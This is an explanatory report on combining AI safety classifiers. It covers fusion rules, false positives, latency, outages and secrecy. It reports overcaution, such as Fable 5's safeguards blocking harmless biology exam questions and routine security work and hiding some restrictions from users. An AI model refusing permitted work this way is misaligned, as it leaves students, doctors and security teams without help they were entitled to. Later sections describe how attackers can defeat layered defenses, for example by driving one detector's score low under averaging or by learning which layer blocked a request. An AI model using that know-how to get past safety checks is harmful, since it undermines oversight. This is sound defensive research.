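Suppose three detectors each catch 90% of harmful requests and flag 1% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. The "any" rule misses harmful requests only when all three detectors miss them, so it catches 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, of them. It also flags 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97%, of harmless requests. The table compares this with the other rules, then repeats the calculation with two of the three detectors identical.

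| Rule | Harmful caught, all independent | Harmless flagged, all independent | Harmful caught, two identical | Harmless flagged, two identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 99.9% | 2.97% | 99% | 1.99% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 90% | 1% |
| All | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 81% | 0.01% |

Under "two of three", the two identical detectors always give the same verdict, so the third never changes the outcome. The developer runs three detectors and gets the performance of one. Duplication lowers what "any" catches because only two detectors get an independent chance at each request, but it raises what "all" catches because two independent flags are enough to block. Real detectors usually fall somewhere between identical and fully independent.

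Adding detectors can greatly increase false positives if a few flags are enough to block. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested spam detectors under a rule that lets a minority of them flag a message. Going from three detectors to seven reduced missed spam to below 0.3% but raised false positives from 2.86% to 11.36%.

### Comparing rules at the same false positive rate

In the example with independent detectors, "any" flags about 100 times as many harmless requests as "two of three", so its higher catch rate doesn't make it the better rule. A developer could lower the thresholds under "two of three" until both rules flagged the same number of harmless requests, and then compare their catch rates.

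Detectors with similar summary scores, such as F1, can catch very different shares of harmful requests when false positives are limited. *Iris Content Guard* reports nearly equal F1 on harmful requests for its own guard (88.8%) and a DeepSeek model (88.5%). When each could flag at most 5% of harmless requests, the Iris guard caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

To compare fusion rules, suppose each detector returns a score instead of a yes or no. Its scores for harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that a threshold flagging 1% of harmless requests catches 90% of harmful ones. For each rule, the developer adjusts the thresholds so that the whole system flags 1% of harmless requests.

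| Rule | Harmful requests missed, all independent | Harmful requests missed, two identical |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.63% | 2.3% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 10% |
| All | 0.72% | 2.0% |
| Average of the scores | 0.004% | 0.6% |

Averaging does best because it uses each detector's score rather than just its vote. Three scores just below their thresholds produce no votes, but together they are strong evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) cites the same finding for sensor networks, where combining scores outperforms combining votes but requires sending more data. Real scores don't follow such tidy curves, and a well-disguised request may score low on every detector, so the advantage is likely to be much smaller in practice.

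### The best rule in theory

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which rule catches the most for a fixed false positive rate. For each request, it computes the likelihood ratio

Λ = *P*(these scores | harmful) / *P*(these scores | harmless)

and flags the request if Λ exceeds a threshold. Every combination of scores that the system flags uses up some of the allowed false positives and catches some harmful requests. The rule flags the combinations that catch the most per false positive, and stops when it has used up the allowance.

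If the detectors are independent, the probability of a set of scores is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log Λ = log Λ₁ + log Λ₂ + log Λ₃

In the three-detector example, a flag adds log(0.90/0.01), or 4.5, and a pass adds log(0.10/0.99), or −2.3. One flag and two passes total about −0.1, almost no evidence either way. Two flags and a pass total 6.7, strong evidence of harm. Since every flag has the same weight, the best rule for yes-or-no verdicts from equally good detectors is to count flags, with the threshold *k* set by how many false positives the developer will accept. For scores that follow bell curves, the best rule is a weighted sum that gives more weight to detectors that better separate harmful from harmless requests.

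The weights can differ greatly between kinds of layer. Suppose a blocklist catches only 10% of harmful requests but flags just 0.01% of harmless ones. A match adds 6.9, enough to outweigh passes from two of the other detectors, while the absence of a match subtracts only 0.1. This supports letting a very precise rule block a request on its own but nearly ignoring it when it finds nothing.

However, the rule has to be that precise. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a similar arrangement on computer security alerts, sending severe rule matches straight to analysts and combining the scores of everything else. At the same alert budget, this arrangement found 56% of the anomalies, compared with 52% for the rules alone. Two methods that combined all the alerts found 63% and 71%. The rules alone had produced 62 false alarms a day even after tuning.

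### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding up the evidence gives the wrong answer when detectors are correlated. Suppose two of the three detectors are identical, both flag a request, and the independent one passes it. Treating all three as independent gives a likelihood ratio of 90 × 90 × 0.101, or about 818. The second flag adds no information, so the correct ratio is 90 × 0.101, or about 9. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is 45% using the first ratio and 0.9% using the second.

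For bell-curve scores with the same spread and correlation in both groups, the weights that correct for this are

*w* = Σ⁻¹*δ*

where *δ* lists how far each detector's average score differs between harmful and harmless requests, and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. Two near-copies then share roughly the weight of one detector. In the example with two identical detectors, this would cut misses from 0.6% to 0.3%. A developer has to estimate the covariances from real requests, though, and has few successful attacks to estimate them from.

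### Putting scores on one scale

Averaging also assumes that a given number means the same thing from every detector. A detector is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are harmful, but many detectors aren't calibrated. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, combined three detectors of AI-generated images that together return five scores. One score was 74% accurate with a cutoff of 0.5 but 85% accurate with a cutoff of 0.06 chosen in hindsight. It ranked the images fairly well but was too low for many generated ones, so it would have pulled down a plain average.

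Platt scaling puts the detectors' scores on a common scale. For each detector, it fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to labeled examples and converts each score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^−(*as* + *b*)). A developer with few harmful examples can instead replace each score with its rank among harmless requests, so that 0.99 means "higher than 99% of harmless requests". Ranks make false positive rates comparable, but they don't show how much evidence of harm each score provides.

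Some scores are too coarse to calibrate precisely. Alfano and colleagues note that language models often return whole numbers. If 0.4% of harmless requests score at least 9 and 3% score at least 8, no threshold flags exactly 1% of them. Scores can also cluster too tightly. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard gave so many scores near 1 that its threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Between 17% and 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run, so the researchers used the majority verdict from three runs.

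A threshold may also work poorly on new traffic. In the same study, thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of ordinary prompts flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. *GuardNet* (2026), which averages the scores of small networks that detect jailbreaks, likewise found that its threshold depended strongly on the data used to choose it.

The developer must also choose what counts as one case. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds by session because a single false flag can interrupt a session of harmless work. At a 1% false positive rate per passage, a session of 100 passages would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the flags were independent.

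### When a verdict is missing

A detector may time out, crash or fail to read a file. If the software records the missing score as 0, the failure counts as a confident vote that the request is harmless. Singh and colleagues found this bug in their own system and fixed it by marking such scores as missing.

The change didn't solve the problem, because the learned combiner had never been trained on missing scores. For a one-pixel image, it received only one of the five scores, and that score put the probability that the image was AI-generated at 1.9%. The combiner returned 99.85%. Three of the four missing scores came from versions of one detector that prepare images in the same way, so they failed together.

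Singh and colleagues found that two fixed rules outside the combiner would have prevented the errors they observed. The first withholds a verdict unless at least two different kinds of detector respond, and the second averages the remaining scores. On a second malformed image, the two detectors that still worked both indicated a real photograph. Their scores averaged 25%, while the combiner had returned 99.9%.

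Voting rules also need a plan for when a detector fails. If one of the three detectors in the example fails, "two of three" requires both of the others to flag a request, and catches 81% of harmful requests. Lowering the requirement to one flag catches 99% but wrongly flags 1.99% of harmless requests. If the rule is that all detectors must flag a request, and a failed detector counts as not flagging it, the system blocks nothing. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer may prefer to withhold answers until the detector recovers, because attackers have a reason to cause failures that make the system more lenient.

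### What the experiments found

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* provides the most direct comparison. It tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors: four guard models and three detectors that read the protected model's activations. The researchers rewrote 647 harmful requests to state their aim with varying degrees of openness, then focused on 344 that a Gemma model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. They set every detector and pair to flag at most 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows how many of the 344 requests each of four pairs missed.

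| Pair | Better detector alone | Either can flag | Average of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 163 | 133 |
| Qwen3Guard and a linear probe | 245 | 274 | 225 |
| Linear probe and attention probe | 259 | 276 | 232 |
| Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard | 153 | 216 | 305 |

Averaging let through fewer requests than "any" in 13 of the 21 pairs. It beat the pair's better detector in seven pairs, while "any" did so in one. But "any" did better than averaging in all six pairs that included Llama Guard 3, which was poor at ranking softly worded requests. When the ranks were averaged, its low ranks cancelled its partner's high ones. Under "any", a weak detector uses up part of the false positive allowance but can't cancel its partner's flags.

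Only averaging WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did better than the best single detector. It let through 20 fewer requests, but that gain is uncertain because gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 153 requests in one part of the study and 162 in another. When a flag from any of the seven detectors was enough to flag a request, 184 got through. With each detector kept at its own 1% threshold, the best pair under this rule let through only 108 requests but flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116, so most of the second detector's apparent benefit came from flagging more.

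Cunningham and colleagues got better results by averaging a probe with a text classifier, and Anthropic uses a nearly equal mix of the two in production. Both detectors were trained for the same narrow subject and were about equally accurate, which may explain why neither made the combined result worse.

Learned combiners have a mixed record. When Jiao and colleagues merged detectors from two model families, adding a fourth to the best three lowered average F1 from 87.7% to 87.4%. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) averaged the safety scores of two models that read images and text. The paper's main averaging method had an average test result of 0.836. A fixed weight chosen on development data lowered this to 0.822, and a third model chosen the same way lowered it to 0.824. A combiner trained on few examples can fit chance patterns in the data.

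Singh and colleagues found that a combiner needs training data similar to the material it will be used on. On 2,000 images of faces, a combiner trained on a different collection was no more accurate than the best single detector. Retraining it on similar faces raised its accuracy to 98.1%, compared with 96.6% for the best detector after Platt scaling. A simple weighted sum did as well as the more complex combiner. Taking the highest of the five detectors' scores gave only 72% accuracy at the standard cutoff, because one detector flagged many real photographs. The real and generated images were compressed differently, which probably made the task easier than it should have been.

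*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) proposes a more flexible combiner. Several detectors run on several versions of the same text, and a neural network weights each prediction separately. The combiner can therefore rely on different detectors for different texts, but it has more weights to learn.

### What an attacker changes

If a flag from any one detector blocks a request, an attacker has to get past every detector. If all the detectors must flag a request to block it, the attacker has to get past only one, and if two of three must flag it, the attacker can concentrate on the two weakest. The "any" rule is therefore the hardest to defeat with the same detectors and thresholds, though Alotaibi and Ahmed showed that an adaptive search can still find requests that pass six weak layers at once.

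If a system averages its detectors' scores, an attacker doesn't have to fool every detector. Suppose the system blocks a request when the average score is above 0. A text classifier gives a harmful request a score of 6, but the attacker finds wording that pushes a probe's score down to −7. The average is −0.5 and the request gets through. Limiting how far one detector can lower the average reduces this risk. If the lowest score counted as −3, the average would be 1.5 and the system would block the request.

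The likelihood ratio supports giving passes less weight when attackers adapt. In the three-detector example, a pass was good evidence of harmlessness because each detector missed only 10% of harmful requests. Suppose attackers learn to evade each detector on half the harmful requests it used to catch, independently of the others. Each detector then misses 55% of harmful requests, and the likelihood ratio for a request with one flag and two passes rises from about 0.9 to about 14. The best rule is now closer to "any", but a combiner trained on the old attacks would still treat the two passes as good evidence of harmlessness.

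In a cascade, the second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. If the second stage can also clear what the first flags, the system follows the "all" rule. Developers compensate for the first stage's misses by making it very sensitive. In an earlier Anthropic cascade that read only text, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known red-team attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

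*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade in which a probe passes only the cases it is uncertain about to a language model. The language model therefore can't correct the probe's confident errors, whether false positives or misses. But beyond a certain share of requests, sending more to the language model increased the overall error, though the uncertainty in this result was wide. A second stage can be better than the first at the uncertain cases without being better at all of them.

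A developer can also average two scores and still let either detector block on its own when its score is very high. For example, each detector's own threshold could allow 0.1% false positives and the average could allow 0.8%, which keeps the total at or below 1%. An attacker who drives one score very low would still have to keep the other below its own threshold.

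## What do extra layers cost in wrongly blocked requests, delay and upkeep?

Suppose a stack has five layers, each flags 1% of harmless requests, and any of them can block a request. If their mistakes are independent, the stack blocks 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of harmless requests. Someone who sends 20 unrelated harmless requests then has a 63% chance of at least one false refusal, compared with 18% for a single layer. Each extra layer also uses more computing power, often adds delay, and gives the developer another component to retest and repair.

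### Why diversity can raise the total

A stack blocks fewer harmless requests when its layers flag the same ones. If five layers each flagged the same 1% of harmless requests, the stack would block only that 1%. If half of each layer's false positives were shared by all five and the rest were independent, the stack would block about 3%.

Layers that respond to different features of a request tend to catch different harmful requests, but they also tend to flag different harmless ones. A blocklist might stop a historian who names a poison, while a classifier might stop a nurse who asks about overdoses without naming a drug. A developer who chooses layers because they miss different attacks may therefore also get more false refusals.

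A second layer could avoid this trade-off if it caught the attacks that the first misses and flagged only harmless requests that the first already flags. To find one, a developer has to test candidates on both attacks and harmless requests, and in the assembled stack, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of the benchmark's harmless requests, far more than expected from the separate tests.

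A developer can also keep the total down by making each layer less sensitive, but each layer will then miss more harmful requests. For five independent layers to block 1% of harmless requests in total, each can flag only about 0.2%.

### When harmful requests are rare

When almost every request is harmless, most of a detector's flags are false alarms, even if its false positive rate is very low. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Ten million requests would include 100 harmful ones. The detector would catch 90 of them and also flag about 5,000 harmless requests, so only about 1.8% of its flags would be correct.

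The next table adds more detectors with the same rates and independent mistakes, any of which can block.

| Detectors | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 5,000 | 56 |
| Two | 99 | 10,000 | 555 |
| Three | 99.9 | 15,000 | 5,550 |

Each detector blocks about 5,000 more harmless requests, but later detectors have fewer harmful ones left to catch. If the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, the later ones catch even fewer. Blocking 555 harmless requests to stop one harmful request might be worthwhile if it asks for help with a biological weapon, but probably not if it asks for help with spam.

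The developer could instead use the second detector to check the first one's flags. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the false ones, the pair catches 85.5 harmful requests and blocks 50 harmless ones. About 63% of the blocked requests are then harmful, but the pair misses 4.5 more harmful requests than the first detector alone.

### Several layers or one better classifier?

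Adding a layer usually raises the false positive rate and uses more compute. A fair test of diversity would compare the stack with the best single classifier the developer could run at the same false positive rate and with the same compute.

We can calculate the effect of holding only the false positive rate constant. Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves, and it misses 10% of harmful requests when it flags 1% of harmless ones. The developer adds a second, equally good classifier, lets either one block a request, and raises both thresholds until the pair together flags 1% of harmless requests.

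| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|
| One classifier | 10% |
| Two, with independent misses and false positives | 2.3% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 between misses and independent false positives | 8.7% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 for both | 7.2% |

Most of the benefit of using two classifiers disappears when their misses are correlated. The pair also needs twice the computation, so a single classifier of twice the size would be better if it missed less than 7.2%. Averaging the two scores could improve the pair's result.

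Published results are mixed. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, the best pair of detectors, in which either one could flag a request, missed only eight fewer of the 344 harmful requests than the best single detector at the same false positive rate. That comparison doesn't include the cost of running the second detector.

Better training can greatly improve a single classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter guard had a higher average F1 than open guards with up to 27 billion parameters. To reduce false positives, the developers generated harmless requests for each harmful subcategory, with the same subject and vocabulary but a different purpose. On seven benchmarks, the small guard flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

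A version with 4 billion parameters flagged 3.5% of the harmless requests. Running it takes roughly as much computation as running five of the smaller guards. If those five had independent false positives and any of them could block a request, they would flag 19.7% of the harmless requests. They would also catch more harmful ones. The real share of harmless requests flagged would be lower, because guards trained on similar data would wrongly flag some of the same requests. These are the developers' own figures, and benchmarks contain more borderline requests than ordinary traffic does.

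The best evidence for diversity is Anthropic's pairing of a text classifier with an activation probe, which beat either detector alone and added almost no computation. A second layer that reuses computation the model has already done is therefore easier to justify than a second full-size text classifier, whose resources could instead go to improving the first.

### Who gets blocked

An average false positive rate can hide much higher rates for some groups of users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. They triggered much more often for people who worked in biology or security.

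*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small undated test, gave 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

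The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. According to the test's write-up, the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions each, that difference could be due to chance. The write-up describes the blocks as misfires, but the results are consistent with Anthropic's account that it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. For the students and doctors affected, the blocks were still false positives.

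In cybersecurity, Anthropic lists debugging, log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering of malware as benign work that Fable 5's classifiers aren't intended to block. Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of a second group of tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, even though it considers them low-risk. Better detection can reduce blocks in the first group, but reducing them in the second may mean accepting more risk.

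The safeguards blocked some benign security work. Rob Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 handed routine incident-response and forensic tasks to the older model. KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026) points out that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly allows security research on systems the user owns, but a filter can't determine who owns a project.

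These blocks can push legitimate users toward models with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own servers, after Claude models refused to help with much of its July breach investigation, according to Antipov's *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (2026). Antipov also cites David Bianco of Cisco Talos, who advises security teams to measure how often AI refuses their legitimate work. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests among AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of such interventions (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

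False positives can also affect people who didn't send the flagged request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger its safeguards. If a customer's traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organization's access to its most cyber-capable models. A customer that gives each user a separate identifier can limit the cutoff to the user whose traffic triggered it.

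### What developers changed

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards several times during the summer of 2026, in both directions.

| Month | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Added a cyber classifier to stop a reported jailbreak | More harmless requests flagged during routine coding and debugging |
| August | Rewrote the biology policy and retrained the classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a less capable model |
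| September | Released Fable 5.1 with revised cyber safeguards | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per coding session |

Only part of the improvement came from better detection. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes some of the September reduction to a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though Fable 5.1 still passes penetration testing and exploit development to other models. The August update helped with lab results and coursework, but Anthropic kept its restrictions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Professional biologists still couldn't use Fable for much of their research, so Anthropic set up a separate verification program for them.

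Anthropic defends the broad launch settings by saying that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. This is a reasonable argument for people who don't work in biology, but biologists bore most of the burden of the early release.

Fable 5 at first restricted some work on developing advanced language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company later apologized and made the restrictions visible. Users can't report a false positive they don't know about, so hidden blocks also deprive the developer of information it needs to fix false positives.

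### Delay and computing cost

The delay a stack adds depends on how the developer arranges the layers. If they run in series, their delays add up. If they run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest. In a cascade, every request waits for the first stage, and only the escalated ones wait for the second:

average delay = *t₁* + *e* × *t₂*

Here *t₁* and *t₂* are the delays of the two stages and *e* is the share of requests that the first stage escalates. The same formula gives the average compute used if *t₁* and *t₂* are instead the amounts of compute each stage uses.

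Suppose a rule-based filter takes 5 milliseconds, a small classifier takes 50, and a language model acting as a judge takes 500. In the cascade, the filter and the classifier run in sequence on every request and escalate 5% to the judge.

| Arrangement | Delay for most requests | Average delay | Requests the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 555 ms | 555 ms | 100% |
| Parallel | 500 ms | 500 ms | 100% |
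| Cascade | 55 ms | 80 ms | 5% |

The cascade is much faster on average, but escalated requests still wait 555 milliseconds. Many of those requests will be harmless questions about sensitive subjects, so the people most likely to be wrongly refused also wait longest.

Running layers in parallel doesn't reduce the computation, and it makes slow responses more common. If five layers each take more than 100 milliseconds on 1% of requests, independently of one another, at least one will be that slow on 4.9% of requests. The calculation is the same as for false positives.

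Vendors' figures give a rough idea of the delay each type of check adds. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* lists less than 5 milliseconds for rules, 15 to 50 for a machine-learning classifier and 25 to 150 for a small language model acting as a judge. Akto's *How much latency do runtime AI guardrails add?* (2026) gives similar figures for rules and small classifiers, but hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds for a language-model judge, which has to process the full context again. Both companies sell related products, and actual delays depend on the hardware, the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users.

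Liu, in *Quantifying the Safety Tax*, measured a smaller relative delay than he had expected. He tested NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit in a setup that made three language model calls, to check the request, answer it and check the answer. The median delay rose by 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%. The increase wasn't statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. The percentage is small partly because the task already took about 6.5 seconds. The same 443 milliseconds would be much more noticeable in a chatbot that normally starts answering in half a second.

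Checks that run after the answer has gone out, such as log review, add no delay for the user. A large stack can also need little computation if the layers that use the most of it process only a small share of the traffic. Anthropic's cascade with a probe, for example, adds an estimated 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

### Retesting and drifting thresholds

Changing one layer can alter the results of the whole stack, because it changes which requests reach the later layers. In a five-layer stack, updating one layer also outdates any measurements of how its failures correlate with those of the other four. If each layer changes once a month, the developer must run five joint tests a month.

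A small change in wording can cause a lot of disruption. In July 2026, OpenAI updated the instructions for a model that reviews the actions of Codex, its coding agent. The blog post *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the reviewer then began flagging ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the earlier instructions four days later.

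Splunk's *What Is a Guardrail in AI?* recommends tracking every version of a safeguard's settings and testing changes on past data before using them. Replaying a sample of ordinary coding sessions would probably have revealed the problem with code uploads. But past traffic contains few attacks, so it can't show whether a change lets more harmful requests through. To check that, the developer needs a separate set of attacks and new attempts to defeat the updated stack.

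A change in traffic can also make a threshold wrong, even if nobody has changed the system. Suppose the scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them. If a new group of customers raises the average score for harmless requests by 0.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 2.1%. A stack with several layers has several thresholds, and one change in traffic may affect all of them.

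When harmful requests are rare, the share of traffic a layer flags is a good estimate of its false positive rate. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 0.0509% of all requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. A developer can therefore notice drift in the false positive rate by watching the flagged share, without labeling every request. That share gives almost no information about misses, though, because catching twice as many harmful requests would barely change it.

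A sudden rise could also come from an attacker sending thousands of attempts. Raising the threshold automatically to restore the old rate would then let more of those attempts through. The developer should have people read a sample of the new flags before changing the threshold.

Customers don't control the provider's safeguards. According to the exam-question test, Anthropic can adjust Fable's classifier without changing the model, so a false positive rate measured one week may not apply the next. A customer whose product depends on biology or security questions could regularly rerun a fixed set of harmless requests to see whether the rate has changed.

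### When a layer is down

The developer has to decide in advance what happens if a layer stops responding. A layer that fails closed blocks requests until it recovers, while one that fails open lets them continue without that layer's check.

Suppose each layer works 99.9% of the time and outages are independent. If layers fail closed, a one-layer stack would be unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and a five-layer stack for about 3.6 hours. If the five layers failed open instead, the service would keep running, but at least one layer would be missing during those 3.6 hours. The remaining layers would still provide some protection.

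Whether a layer should fail open or closed depends on what it protects against. Splunk recommends that safety-critical checks fail closed and that minor ones, such as adjustments to tone, fail open. OpenAI tells customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to fail closed when the review of those actions is unavailable. An agent can do irreversible damage, which is usually worse than a delay.

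Developers can also limit the effects of an outage. If only the biology classifier is down, the system could keep answering questions that a simple subject filter classifies as unrelated to biology and send the rest to a less capable model. The filter will make mistakes too, so developers should test this backup before an outage.

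## Do secrecy, randomization and frequent changes make a stack harder to defeat?

An adaptive attacker usually needs many attempts to defeat a stack, and learns something from each one. Developers can slow the attacker down by hiding how the stack reached its decision, choosing safeguards at random, or changing them often. Hiding which layer blocked a request can force the attacker to make many more attempts. Randomization adds few attempts unless something stops the attacker from trying again. Frequent changes mostly shorten how long a successful attack keeps working.

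### What an attacker learns from each response

At a minimum, an attacker learns whether the stack answered or refused. If the response includes a classifier's score, the attacker can also see whether new wording came closer to passing. If the response identifies the layer that blocked the request, the attacker can work on the layers one at a time.

Suppose a stack has three layers, and for each layer one change of wording in 100 gets a request through. An attacker who sees only a refusal has to find the right change for all three layers at once, which takes 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, attempts on average. If the refusal shows which layer blocked the request, the attacker can find the three changes separately, in about 300 attempts. The gap is smaller in practice, because a change that helps with one layer may hurt with another, and because attackers have better methods than guessing.

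*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that a pipeline built by FAR.AI stopped every standard attack on a set of plainly dangerous requests, but failed to stop most attempts designed to defeat layered defenses. The pipeline used small open models, so commercial stacks may hold up better. But it was also much stricter than a commercial service could be, refusing 15% of harmless requests.

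McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues' *STACK* (2025) recommends making all refusals look alike. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the protected model could write the refusal. To keep response times the same, the paper suggests running the remaining layers even after one has flagged the request. It also advises developers not to release their safeguard models, or close relatives of them, publicly, so that attackers can't practice on them. Training on private data or starting from an unreleased base model makes practice on other models less useful.

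Running the remaining layers after a block takes little extra compute, because a stack blocks only a small share of its traffic. A cascade's timing is harder to hide. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a check can delay an answer. An attacker who sees an answer pause and then resume can infer that one stage flagged it and another cleared it. To hide this, the developer would have to delay every answer or send all traffic to the second stage, which would lose most of the compute the cascade saves.

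Developers also have a reason to label blocks clearly. When a classifier stops an answer, Anthropic returns a refusal code with a category and an explanation, so a customer's software can retry the request on another model. If classifier blocks looked like ordinary refusals, the software couldn't easily detect when to retry.

A block can reveal something about the blocked material as well as the safeguards. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how defenders can treat a guardrail's reaction as a sign of a security issue. An attacker could use the reaction in the same way.

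### What is worth keeping secret

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Security engineers apply this principle more widely by assuming that an attacker knows the design. A key is a good secret to rely on because it is easy to replace and hard to guess. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

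A classifier's threshold is a poor substitute for a cryptographic key. An attacker who can adjust a request's score gradually can halve the threshold's possible range with each response, so ten responses narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. Changing the threshold also doesn't stop a disguised request that scores far below it.

Developers have reason to hide thresholds and verdicts because classifiers, unlike good ciphers, fail on some inputs even when nothing has leaked. Hiding this information forces an attacker to make more attempts to find those inputs, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker. If the developer suspends accounts after five flags, the attacker in the three-layer example would need about 60 accounts when the stack reveals which layer refused, and about 200,000 when it doesn't.

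These two positions are compatible, because a developer can hide verdicts from the public but test the stack with attackers who know the design and see every verdict. If the stack does well only against uninformed testers, its protection may disappear after a leak. Hiding verdicts also doesn't stop every attack, since some of FAR.AI's attempts succeeded against a pipeline the attackers hadn't been able to study.

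### What secrecy costs evaluators and users

Outside evaluators need much of the information a developer would hide from attackers, including each layer's verdicts. Developers can share it privately, but then they and the evaluators have to agree on what to make public.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators therefore study the information and publish evidence and conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*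 (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. A report on misuse safeguards would raise a different concern, because details of successful attacks would directly help attackers.

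OpenAI started a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the other terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

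The pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The pilot's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so they may provide little evidence of how well the public safeguards stop misuse.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another person said the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider trade secrets.

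For misuse safeguards, evaluators could avoid some of this conflict by publishing results without the attacks behind them. They could report that the second layer missed 10 of the 50 attacks that passed the first, and describe how skilled the attackers were, without revealing the attacks' wording or the layers' thresholds. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators' choice of attacks.

Secrecy also makes it harder for users to contest a mistaken block. OpenAI asks people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send its support staff the exact safety message they received. If every refusal looked the same, staff couldn't tell from this message which layer had made the mistake. A reference number would let staff look up the verdict without revealing it to the user.

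Staff also need a way to reverse the decision. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has committed a violation, it blocks the identifier that a customer's software has assigned to that user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so explaining the error wouldn't restore that identifier's access.

### Choosing a classifier at random

One argument for randomization comes from game theory. Suppose a developer can run only one of two classifiers on each request, and an attacker can write a harmful request as either a riddle or a story.

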